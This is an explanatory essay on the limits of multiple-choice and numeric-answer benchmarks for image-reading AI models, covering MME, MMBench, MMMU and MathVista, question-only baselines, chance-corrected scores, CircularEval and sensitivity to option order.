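# The limits of multiple-choice and numeric-answer benchmarks for AI models that read images

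## What the four benchmarks ask and how they are scored

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, such as photographs, charts or exam pages, along with text and replies in text. Developers and researchers compare these models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images with known correct answers. Four widely used benchmarks, MME, MMBench, MMMU and MathVista, appeared in 2023. Nearly all of their questions call for a closed answer ("yes" or "no", the letter of an option, or a number), so a program can mark them. The scores can be hard to interpret because a model can choose the right letter without understanding the picture, and sometimes without being given the picture at all.

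The design of these models helps to explain how that can happen. Most combine an image encoder, a language model trained separately on text, and a connector that joins the two, a design that Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) set out in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built a large system of this type and trained only the connector. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the connector converts each vector into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as a single sequence and writes an answer. The encoder in this system has about 400 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, while the language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion.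 Such a system has almost all its factual knowledge before it can process images.

A few models released in 2026, including Google's Gemma-4 12B, have no separate encoder and pass patches of pixels almost directly to the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers of these models learn to do the work of an encoder.

Early accounts of multimodal models relied on impressive examples, such as a poem a model had written about a picture. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) objected that such case studies show little about overall performance, and *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) made much the same complaint. A fixed question set gives every model the same test, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it.

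### Items, options and accuracy

Liu and colleagues define one benchmark question, or item, as a package of four things: an image, a question, a set of options and the correct answer. One of their examples asks how many apples there are in the image, with the options A. 4, B. 3, C. 2 and D. 1. The stored answer is A. The other options are distractors, wrong answers that ought to look plausible. The model receives the image, the question and the options, and a marking program compares the letter in its reply with the stored one. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two agree:

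accuracy = (number of items answered correctly) ÷ (number of items)

A model that answers A may have counted four apples, picked a letter at random, which succeeds one time in four, or noticed only "several apples" and chosen the largest number. All three count equally toward accuracy.

### The four question sets

The four benchmarks are MME, MMBench, *MMMU* and *MATHVISTA*. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains college-level problems, and *MATHVISTA* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains mathematical ones.

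| Benchmark | Items | Source | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2,374 (two for each of 1,187 images) | Public image datasets, new photographs and generated images; all questions new | Yes or no |
| MMBench | 3,217 | Over 80% from the internet; the rest pair images from public datasets with new questions | Two to four options |
| MMMU | 11,550 | Textbooks, lecture materials and online sources | 94% multiple-choice, 6% short open answers |
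| MathVista | 6,141 | 28 existing datasets and 3 new ones | 55% multiple-choice; the rest integers, decimals or lists |

MME has 14 subtasks. Ten test what its designers call perception, such as existence, counting, colour and landmarks, and four test cognition, such as reading a short piece of code. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Fu and colleagues also tried multiple choice, but found that the models of the time might not be able to follow the more complex instructions.

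MME scores each subtask out of 200 points by adding the percentage accuracy to "accuracy+", a stricter percentage that credits an image only when both answers are right. The maximum total is 2,000 points for perception and 800 for cognition. Subtasks count equally regardless of size, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on the 40 code questions but by only 0.25 on the 400 landmark questions.

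For MMBench, Liu and colleagues listed 20 abilities, wrote 10 to 20 sample questions for each, and had student volunteers add more until every ability had at least 125. These figures describe the revised version of April 2024. GPT-4 translated the questions for a parallel Chinese version, and people checked the translation. MMBench's main score is stricter than plain accuracy. Under its CircularEval rule, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks the right option every time the options rotate to new positions.

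More than 50 university students collected the questions in MMMU, which cover 30 subjects from art to engineering. Yue and colleagues left out law and linguistics because they could not find enough questions with images in those subjects. They also advised the students to prefer questions whose answers appeared separately, for instance at the back of the textbook. They hoped this would limit contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or their answers in a model's training data. They wanted to track progress towards AI that matches highly skilled adults. In their view, such a system must do well on MMMU, but a strong result does not prove that a system has reached that level.

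The overall MMMU score is a micro-average, which weights every item equally, so fields with more items affect it more. Of the 10,500 test items, 2,784 are in technology and engineering and 947 are in the humanities and social sciences.

MathVista consists mostly of items from earlier datasets. Lu and colleagues reviewed more than 70 datasets of questions about images, took mathematical items from 19 of them, and added items from nine sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of 400 items per source. To fill gaps, they wrote another 736 questions about puzzle figures, function plots and illustrations from scientific papers. In one item, the model must find the mode (53) in a table of the laps a racing driver completed on five days. In another, it must choose which of four types a graphed function most likely belongs to.

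A published score often covers only part of a benchmark. MMMU has 150 development items, 900 validation items and 10,500 test items. MathVista has a 1,000-item subset, testmini, and a 5,141-item test set whose answers its designers keep private to prevent contamination. MMBench's designers publish the answers to about 40% of its items and withhold the rest. The small public portions are more convenient to use. Lu and colleagues took their main MathVista results from testmini, and the MMMU results table gives only a validation score for GPT-4o and several other well-known models.

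A model's MMMU score can differ considerably between the validation and test items. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, scored 51.1% on the validation items and 44.7% on the test items. Two MMMU scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same portion of the benchmark.

### Why the designers chose closed answers

If a model may reply as it likes, somebody has to decide whether the reply is right. One solution is to demand the exact words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced a large dataset of open questions about images, partly because short answers lend themselves to automatic marking in a way that image captions do not. They collected ten human answers to each question and scored a model's reply by the number of people, n, who had given exactly that answer:

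accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

An answer earned full credit if at least three people had given the same one. Before comparing answers, the program converted them to lower case, turned number words into digits, and removed articles and punctuation. Agrawal and colleagues rejected looser measures of similarity because these often group words that a marker must distinguish, such as "left" and "right".

Exact matching can mark correct answers wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that replies "bicycle" and gets no credit because the stored answer is "bike". Even people who could see the image scored only 72.67% on the VQA questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, and Agrawal and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the scoring did not recognise synonyms and plurals.

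A human judge would accept "bicycle" at once, but judges have biases, a second group may not reproduce the verdicts of the first, and a laboratory would have to pay people again after every experiment. The expense also keeps test sets small. OwlEval, an earlier benchmark that relied on human judges, had 82 questions. Fu and colleagues thought that a language model such as GPT could also be an inaccurate and subjective judge. Asking for an option letter or a number avoids most of these problems, because marking is cheap and repeatable and does not depend on anyone's taste. Yue and colleagues present their mixture of multiple-choice questions and short open answers as a compromise between complexity and practicality.

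These are good reasons, but they all concern marking. They do not show that a correct letter is good evidence that the model used the picture. A list of options weakens that evidence in one respect, because it puts the right answer in front of the model. Marking closed answers is not trivial either, since many models surround their choice with explanation. MMBench and MathVista both ended up using GPT-4 to find the answer inside the reply.

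### Question-only models in earlier datasets

Researchers knew well before 2023 that a model might answer questions about images from the questions alone. To try to prevent this, Agrawal and colleagues asked the people who wrote the VQA questions to stump an imaginary smart robot and to write only questions that require the image. They then trained some models on the questions without the images, as a baseline.

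The best of these question-only models scored 50.39% on open-ended questions, compared with 57.75% for the best model that also received the image. A model that received only the image scored 28.13%, slightly less than the 29.66% from answering "yes" to everything. Most of the gain from adding the image came on questions that were neither yes/no nor number questions, where accuracy rose from 30.03% to 43.08%. Accuracy rose from 78.41% to 80.50% on yes/no questions and from 34.68% to 36.77% on number questions.

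People who answered from common sense, without seeing the image, scored 40.81%, well below the question-only model. The model had trained on several hundred thousand questions from the same dataset, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it had learned statistical patterns in them, such as that a question about the colour of a banana has the answer "yellow". Question-only scores were also higher than image-only scores on two other early datasets, DAQUAR and COCO-QA, according to Kafle and Kanan's 2016 survey, *Visual Question Answering*.

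*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how strong the habits were. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the VQA questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further scored 87%, because the question writers could see the picture, and people seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does.

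The answers have to vary for the same question, because a model can still learn which answer goes with which opening words when answers are balanced only across the whole dataset. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang et al., 2015) did this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes by asking people to alter the scene until the answer flipped. Photographs cannot be altered this way, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model without the image then cannot tell the two cases apart. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has roughly twice as many image-question pairs as the original.

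Balancing the questions made it harder for models to answer from the wording alone, but did not prevent it. A question-only model trained on the original data fell from 48.21% to 41.40% on the balanced questions, still far above the 24.04% that comes from always giving the most common answer. The strongest model with access to images fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, so it had also been relying on the wording. The workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the original questions. For example, photographs of bananas that are not yellow are rare.

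None of the four 2023 benchmarks routinely pairs its images in this way. MME does the reverse, keeping the image and changing the question, so the wording may still give the answer away. The question-only models of 2015 learned from the dataset's own training questions, whereas a current language model brings extensive outside knowledge to questions it may never have seen. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this makes the old concern pressing again, and report that GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice validation items without the image.

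Suppose, then, that a developer announces 71.4% on MMMU, the figure that Lee and colleagues report for GLM-5.2 with its added encoder. The reader has to judge how much of that score depends on using the image in the way the items were meant to require, and how much the model would have earned regardless. (Without images, the same system scores 63.6%.)

The order of the checks matters because later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. The first check covers the questions and the abilities they require. The next two cover what guessing and the answer options contribute to a score, and how the marking program treats replies. A model's score without the image means little until these are done. If that score is high, the next step is to find out why and to test whether the model's correct answers change when the content of the image does. The final checks cover the stored answers,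 some of which may be wrong, and whether a gap of a point or two between models is large enough to take seriously.

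## Which abilities the questions draw on, and which they leave out

Developers usually quote a benchmark score to support a larger claim. Before judging the score, a reader can state that claim in one sentence and compare it with what the items require. Suppose a hospital wants a multimodal model that can find abnormalities in its scans, and a developer offers an MMMU score as evidence. MMMU includes medical images, but its items mostly test whether the model can pick the right option after someone has chosen an informative image, asked about the relevant feature and listed the possible answers. The hospital would also want the model to notice an abnormality nobody had asked about, point to it, and say if a scan was too blurred to use.

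The subject matter of the questions has to fit the claim too. Yue and colleagues report that GPT-4V, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, scored 55.7% overall on the MMMU test items, but 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences and 41.7% in technology and engineering. All the models they tested did very poorly on some less common kinds of image, such as sheet music and chemical structures. The overall score would therefore be weak evidence for a claim about chemistry diagrams.

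### The four parts of an item

Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning. The model must also give its answer in the required form, so it can lose the mark for at least four different reasons.

One biology item shows a section through undisturbed layers of sedimentary rock, with the positions of fossils from three related species, A, B and C. The model has to choose the most probable of five statements about them. The item breaks down as follows:

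- **Perception:** find the layers in which each species appears.
- **Knowledge:** recall that in undisturbed rock the lower layers are older.
- **Reasoning:** work out the order in which the species appeared, and test the five statements against it.
- **Format:** give the letter of the chosen statement.

The stored answer is E, that species C existed before species B. GPT-4V read the diagram correctly, recalled the rule about layers and correctly ordered the species as C, then B, then A. It then chose the statement that B descended from A, which contradicts that order, and scored zero.

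GPT-4V also scored zero on an item about oxygen masks on a plane, for a different reason. The question was which of several pictures reconciles self-interest with concern for others. The experts reviewing the reply judged that its idea and reasoning were correct, but that GPT-4V matched the idea to picture 3 instead of picture 2. A reply can also earn full marks despite an error in its working. On a cost-accounting item, GPT-4V calculated the correct $190 per unit, then derived $0.19, flagged that figure as seemingly too low, and returned to $190.

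The total score cannot separate these cases. If a model gets each of the four parts right 90% of the time, and the parts fail independently, it completes all four on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of items. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a model that is perfect at knowledge, reasoning and format but misreads 34% of the images would also score about 66%, yet it would be a much worse choice for reading scans.

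Researchers can use extra tests to separate the abilities a question draws on, such as reading a diagram and solving the problem it shows. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, gave five models physics problems with diagrams, then replaced each diagram with a correct description written by a person. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-4 Maverick had fairly similar scores with the diagrams, 44.0% and 39.2%. With the descriptions, Gemini solved 61% of the problems it had previously failed, and LLaMA solved only 7% of those it had failed. Misreading diagrams was apparently Gemini's main difficulty, while LLaMA could not solve most of its failed problems even with the descriptions. The method is inexact because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, and a human description may pick out what matters in the diagram, which is part of solving the problem. Neither effect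 seems likely to explain such a large difference between the models.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of follow-up questions to diagnose errors on questions that need outside facts. In one example, a model shown a pale tussock moth wrongly placed its origin in North America. The researchers first check whether the model recognises the moth by seeing if it says yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. If it does, they repeat the original question with the name included. If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. If it still fails, it probably lacks the fact. Vo and colleagues caution that these labels are practical diagnoses and do not prove what caused an error.

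The same ambiguity affects training. *ThinkWise* (2026) points out that developers often train multimodal models to reason by rewarding them only for correct final answers, which treats a misread image and a faulty deduction as the same failure.

### How much the language model contributes

The language model inside a multimodal model supplies most of the knowledge and reasoning, so a better one can raise the score with no change to the part that processes images. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, on MMBench. All three had the same image encoder and the same training data of images and text. Only the language model differed:

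| Language model in LLaVA | MMBench overall | Coarse perception | Attribute reasoning | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 63.4% | 70.0% | 77.6% | 33.2% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 66.9% | 73.1% | 75.5% | 35.9% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 72.3% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 46.2% |

Logical reasoning improved most, as expected, and attribute reasoning hardly changed. More surprisingly, the score for coarse perception, which covers qualities such as a picture's style, setting and mood, rose by more than eight points. A higher score on "perception" items therefore does not prove that the image encoder is better.

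The stronger language models were probably making better use of the same visual information rather than ignoring the pictures, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 2.9% on MMBench from the text alone under the benchmark's strict rule of rotating the options.

How much a language model can do without images depends heavily on the benchmark, and on MMMU it can do a lot. Brown and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family, with language models of three sizes, both with and without the images. On MMMU, moving to a larger language model raised the no-image score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding based on videos of rooms, the no-image score stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from vision.

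Yue and colleagues concluded that MMMU requires a model to interpret text and image jointly, because giving text-only models automatic captions of the images helped little. Vicuna-13B rose from 31.0% to 32.7% on the test items, and FLAN-T5-XXL from 31.2% to 31.9%. But LLaVA-1.5, which wrote the captions, itself scored only about 34% on MMMU, and its captions may have left out the details that mattered. The experiment shows that poor captions do not help weak language models much. It does not rule out that a strong language model could answer many of the items without a caption.

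If a new release of a product has a new language model, a higher MMMU score alone is not a reason to expect that the release reads charts or scans better than the previous one.

### What kinds of mistakes models make

Error analysis is the usual way to look behind a score. Experts read a sample of wrong replies and assign each one a main cause. Yue and colleagues did this for 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, and researchers have since published comparable analyses of newer models on other benchmarks:

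| Model and benchmark | Perception | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V on MMMU (2023) | 35% | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMR-Life (2026) | 12% | 17% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMGist (2026) | 22.8% | 17.9% | 41.5% |

The remaining errors include misunderstanding the question. *MMR-Life* (2026) tests reasoning over several everyday images and covers 140 errors from each of its two models. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) selects 7,262 items from 18 existing benchmarks, including MMMU and MathVista, and analyses the errors of the best of the 27 models tested.

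These figures are not enough to conclude that models can now largely perceive images correctly and mainly need better reasoning. Yuan and colleagues removed items that text-only models often answered and items that nearly all models solved, so their questions are not a fair sample of MMMU's. The error categories also differ. Yue and colleagues counted a failure to interpret a specialised symbol as missing knowledge, for example when GPT-4V detected a double circle in a computer science diagram but did not identify it as the mark of an "accept state". The same failure might count as a perception error in *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning whose definition of that category includes misreading symbols and diagrams.

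Perception is also still the largest category of error in some analyses from 2025. It accounted for 51.3% of the errors on MathVista by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, according to *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025). In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025), perception accounted for 43% of 36 errors on an earth science exam, including four of the six made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested. Six errors is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to generalise from one benchmark to another.

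A further experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that perception and reasoning limit models separately. They ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. From low to high effort, the average score rose from 38.9% to 49.1% on science and mathematics items, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% on visual perception items. They infer that the quality of the visual encoding limits perception. They did not test this by varying the encoder, but the result suggests that longer deliberation seldom helps a model that has misread the picture.

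### What closed items leave out

Nearly every multiple-choice or numeric-answer question has a correct option or number, so "the picture doesn't show that" is almost never the right reply. Some MMBench questions list "Can't judge" as an option, but this reminds the model that the picture may not contain the answer. A user who photographs a medicine label and asks for the dose gives no such reminder.

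*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a test of whether models decline to answer when the image doesn't contain the answer. It uses unedited photographs. Half of its 300 questions are unanswerable, most often because the relevant object is too small or something blocks the view. Given only the image and the question, eight open models declined to answer 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked instead whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%.

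Some of that improvement came from indiscriminate caution, since the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the questions that did have an answer. Even so, their overall accuracy in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones rose from 57.2% to 81.7%. The models evidently had this ability to a considerable extent, but ordinary questions did not bring it out. All three closed models were smaller versions (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini), and their makers' largest models may behave differently.

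Benchmarks with unanswerable questions can contain cues that reveal which ones are unanswerable. A simple classifier trained by He and Chen used an item's question and options, but not its image, to predict whether the item was answerable. It was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD, an earlier benchmark of this kind, because the designers had created unanswerable items by deleting options or using standard wording. On the table questions in another benchmark, TUBench, a classifier given only the image was right more than 99% of the time, because blanked-out cells marked the unanswerable ones.

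For VAD-R, He and Chen discarded questions whose wording gave such clues, and the text-only classifier then scored 48%, about the same as tossing a coin. But they used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to filter the questions and to check the result, so a different model might still find clues. A human reviewer also found only 93 of 100 sampled annotations fully correct. Neither weakness plausibly explains the gap between 16% and 95%.

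Closed items also do not require the model to say where in the image it found the evidence, so a model can pick the correct letter after looking at the wrong part of a chart. Locating the evidence matters most when a model can use tools to enlarge or transform an image. *AdaptMMBench* (2026) attributes 42.3% of GPT-5's errors in such a setting to failures like zooming in on the wrong region.

The questions also don't test whether a model can describe an image without being told what to look for. A model asked how many apples there are learns from the question that the image contains apples and that their number matters. Jaiswal and colleagues had models describe physics and geometry diagrams before seeing the question, and counted a description as correct only if the objects, the scientific explanation and the values were all right. Accuracy was low for models of every size. Seeing the question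 first improved the descriptions of physics diagrams but worsened those of geometry diagrams. Jaiswal and colleagues think the geometry questions were too short to guide the models, which then invented details.

Accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence. A right or wrong answer gets the same mark whether the model was certain of it or barely preferred it to another. Vo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models rarely flagged degraded medical images, even when prompted to, and gave overconfident wrong answers about degraded charts.

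Finally, each item allows the model only one reply. The model cannot ask for a sharper photograph or check what the user meant, and nobody corrects it to see whether it reconsiders. A good score is therefore no evidence of how it would behave in a longer conversation.

### Is a high score necessary, and is it sufficient?

The designers of these benchmarks can fairly say that no question set covers everything. Liu and colleagues divided MMBench into 20 abilities so that a single total would not hide a model's weaknesses. Yue and colleagues call a high MMMU score necessary but not sufficient for "Expert AGI", meaning AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. College exams are a sensible place to start, because universities already use them to assess people with specialised training. But nobody has established how MMMU scores compare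 with the performance of that top tenth, and an expert's work involves more than exams.

The evidence strongly supports "not sufficient". Before Yuan and colleagues filtered their pool of items, the 27 models they tested averaged 72.9% on the items from MMMU and its harder successor, MMMU-Pro, but only 31.1% on visual logic puzzles. After filtering, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 70.2% on the MMMU and MMMU-Pro items and 40.4% on the puzzles. Some of the puzzles come from ZeroBench, whose designers set out to defeat current models, so the size of the gap partly reflects the choice of puzzles.

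*MME-CC* (2025) argues that MathVista and MMMU lean too far towards reasoning in text. Its 1,173 questions depend on visual information, with tasks such as mazes, jigsaws and matching street views to satellite maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.66% and GPT-5 scored 40.25%, while people scored 95.86% on a sample of 99 questions. The designers had used leading models to remove easy questions, which lowers the models' scores relative to the human score, and the results are for models from 2025. Even so, good exam results evidently did not guarantee visual skills that most people have.

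Whether a high overall score on MMMU is necessary is harder to assess. The human scores, from 76.2% to 88.6%, come from 90 final-year students, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each could consult textbooks and answered 30 questions in their own subject, so nobody took the whole exam. An excellent radiologist might do badly on the music questions. A high overall score is necessary only for a system that is meant to be expert in all these subjects at once, which is what Yue and colleagues had in mind.

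Such a system could lose some marks for reasons unrelated to its ability. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of its attempts at MMBench questions, mostly when asked to name celebrities, and Liu and colleagues estimate that perfect answers to those questions would have raised its score from 74.3% to 76.2%. Refusals made up 3% of its MMMU errors, and mistakes in the stored answers made up 2%. These effects are too small to explain a score of 50%, but they make it unreasonable to insist on 90% rather than 87%. Yue and colleagues call for "strong performance" without naming a figure.

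## How much guessing and the answer options can add to a score

Random guessing scores 50% on average on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. How impressive an accuracy figure is depends on this average, called the chance level. A score of 40% shows considerable ability on ten-option questions and much less on four-option questions, and it is below the chance level on yes/no questions. The content or wording of the options may also point to the right one, which can help a model do better than random guessing.

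### The chance-corrected score

The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the items and guesses at random on the rest. It gets all the known items right, plus a share c of the others, where c is the chance level. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × c

Rearranging gives the chance-corrected score, which is an estimate of k:

k = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

After correction for guessing, a model that only guesses scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. The correction assumes that the model answered 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed a quarter of the other 40% correctly, which added ten percentage points.

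If the items have different numbers of options, c is the average chance level over all of them. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that random choice scores 22.1% on MMMU's validation items, presumably because some items have more than four options or none. With that value of c, GPT-4o's score of 69.1% on those items becomes 60.3%.

The correction never changes the order of models on a single benchmark, since it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. It is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. Questions that ask for a number have a lower chance level, but it isn't always close to zero. Some numbers are much more common answers than others, as "2" was in the VQA dataset.

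Repeated attempts raise the odds quickly. The DatologyAI team, in *DatBench* (2026), give the probability that at least one of M random guesses at an item with N options is right:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

Ten independent random guesses at a four-option item have a 94% chance of including at least one correct answer. A model's success in "at least one of ten attempts" at such an item is therefore almost no evidence that it can solve the item.

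### When a model neither knows nor guesses evenly

The formula fails if a model can rule out some of the options. Suppose a model can always eliminate two of the four and then picks at random between the other two. Its accuracy is 50% and its chance-corrected score is 33%, although it knew none of the answers. It deserves some credit if it used the picture to eliminate the two options, since that takes some of the ability the item tests, but none if they were obviously wrong even without the picture.

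Systematic mistakes can lower a score below what guessing would give. A model that always confuses left and right would score 0% on left-or-right questions, and its chance-corrected score would be −100%.

Models also don't guess evenly among the letters. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models spread their choices fairly evenly on easy tasks, but that on hard ones LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as expected, wherever that option appeared in the list. The preference appears when the model is unsure, which is when the formula assumes it guesses evenly.

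A model's preference for one letter matters little if the right answers are spread evenly, because a model that always picks A from four options is still right a quarter of the time. If the answers are spread unevenly, a model can beat chance by favoring the most common letter. On MMMU's validation items, choosing the most frequent answer scores 26.8%, nearly five points more than random choice. The risk is greater when language models write the questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), most of the models tested tended to put the right answer under A when they wrote mathematics questions, and models that wrote questions about images also had position preferences. Shuffling the options before release removes the problem.

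### MME's paired questions

MME has two yes-or-no questions for each image, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other "no". A subtask score is the sum of accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and accuracy+, the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. Random guessing gets half the questions right and both questions right for a quarter of the images, so it scores 50 + 25 = 75 on average. A model that always answers "yes" gets one question right for every image, so it scores 50 + 0 = 50.

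| Strategy | Accuracy | Accuracy+ | Subtask score (of 200) | Perception total (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 50 | 500 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 75 | 750 |
| All correct | 100% | 100% | 200 | 2,000 |

A perception score of 750 may look like modest ability, but it is what a coin would earn. To correct for this, suppose a model understands a fraction k of the images, answers both questions about those correctly, and guesses on the rest. Its expected subtask score is 200k + 75(1 − k), or 75 + 125k, so over the ten perception subtasks

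k = (perception score − 750) ÷ 1,250

WeMM had the highest perception score of the 30 models that Fu and colleagues tested, at 1,621.66. That is 81% of the maximum, but 70% after correcting for guessing. GPT-4V's 1,409.43 falls from 70% to 53%. Part of GPT-4V's deficit comes from the 340 celebrity questions, on all of which it scored zero. That is practically impossible through bad luck, so it probably declined to answer them, as it often did with celebrities in MMBench.

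Accuracy+ helps distinguish random guessing from giving the same reply to both questions about an image, since either would produce an accuracy of about 50%. PandaGPT, one of the weaker models, had an accuracy of exactly 50% and an accuracy+ of exactly 0% on counting, position, colour, reading text and arithmetic. It must have answered exactly one question correctly for every image, so it evidently gave the same reply to both.

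A model can also have a good total score while scoring at or below chance on a subtask. LLaVA came fifth of the 30 models in perception, but earned only 42.5 points on arithmetic, where guessing would earn 75 on average. That subtask has only 20 images, so bad luck may explain some of the shortfall, but the result is no evidence that LLaVA could do the arithmetic.

Accuracy+ offers no protection, however, when the wording of the questions gives both answers away.

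### How CircularEval works

MMBench's CircularEval rule applies a similar idea to multiple-choice questions. The evaluation program puts an item with N options to the model N times, and between passes it moves the first option to the end of the list and relabels the options from A. One wrong reply loses the item. Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with their question about the number of apples in a picture, to which the right answer is 4:

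| Pass | A | B | C | D | Right letter | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | B |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

The model fails the third pass and scores zero on the item, despite three correct replies. The program can stop at the first failure, so a question with four options takes less than four times as much computing as a single pass.

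A model that guesses afresh on each pass has a (1/4)⁴, or 0.39%, chance of succeeding on a four-option item, instead of 25%. A model that always replies "A" never succeeds, because the right answer is A in only one pass. Random guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer options, 3.7% of the time with three and 25% with two. MMBench includes two- and three-option items, so its overall chance level is higher than 0.39%.

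Liu and colleagues compared one pass with full rotation on MMBench's development items. Their models date from 2023 and early 2024:

| Model | One pass | All rotations | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 34.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 73.7% | 62.5% | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 75.8% | 67.2% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | 10.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 4.7 |

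OpenFlamingo lost almost all of its apparent ability when the answer options were rotated. Among the top models, GPT-4V led InternLM-XComposer2 by 1.3 points in a single pass but trailed it by 4.8 points under rotation.

CircularEval also penalizes occasional slips, so not all of the drop comes from removing guesses. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time on every item, with independent errors, would pass all four rotations on only 81% of items. The rule also heavily penalizes partial knowledge. A model that can always narrow four options to two, and then guesses, would score 50% in one pass and about 6% under rotation. A CircularEval score therefore measures how reliably a model answers, and readers should not compare it with a single-pass score from another source.

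### Option order in newer models

More recent findings on option order seem to conflict. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of questions in Vietnamese, reports that shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33% and did not change the ranking of models. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) found that reordering the options changed most of a model's answers.

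LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the 191 questions of V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options, two for two). Accuracy hardly changed, from 41.4% in the original order to an average of 40.3% over all orders. But the model gave the same answer in every order on only 17.3% of the questions, and the right answer in every order on 7.3%.

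The two findings are compatible because a model can gain as many right answers as it loses when the options move, which changes its individual answers but not its accuracy. The stable average in *VMMU* is good evidence that option order did not distort the comparison between models, but it does not rule out lucky guesses. Random guessing would score about 36% on the mixture of two-option and four-option questions in the LLaVA test. LLaVA's score of 41.4% falls to 8% after correcting for chance, close to the 7.3% that stayed correct under every reordering.

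Reordering only the wrong options can also change a model's answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, LLaVA had to identify the cartoon character on a clock. The right answer, Mickey Mouse, stayed second in the list, but LLaVA switched to Bugs Bunny when the three wrong options were reordered. CircularEval can miss some of these failures because it tries only four of the 24 possible orders, all of them rotations of the same list.

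A model's answer can change with the order of the options because language models read them in sequence, so the internal representation of each option depends on its position and on the options before it. Cheng and colleagues changed LLaVA so that all options had the same starting position and could not influence one another. On 75 four-option questions, the share that got the same answer in all 24 orders of the options rose from 49% to 93%. Accuracy in the original order fell from 42.7% to 38.7%, but the share answered correctly in every order rose from 17.3% to 38.7%.

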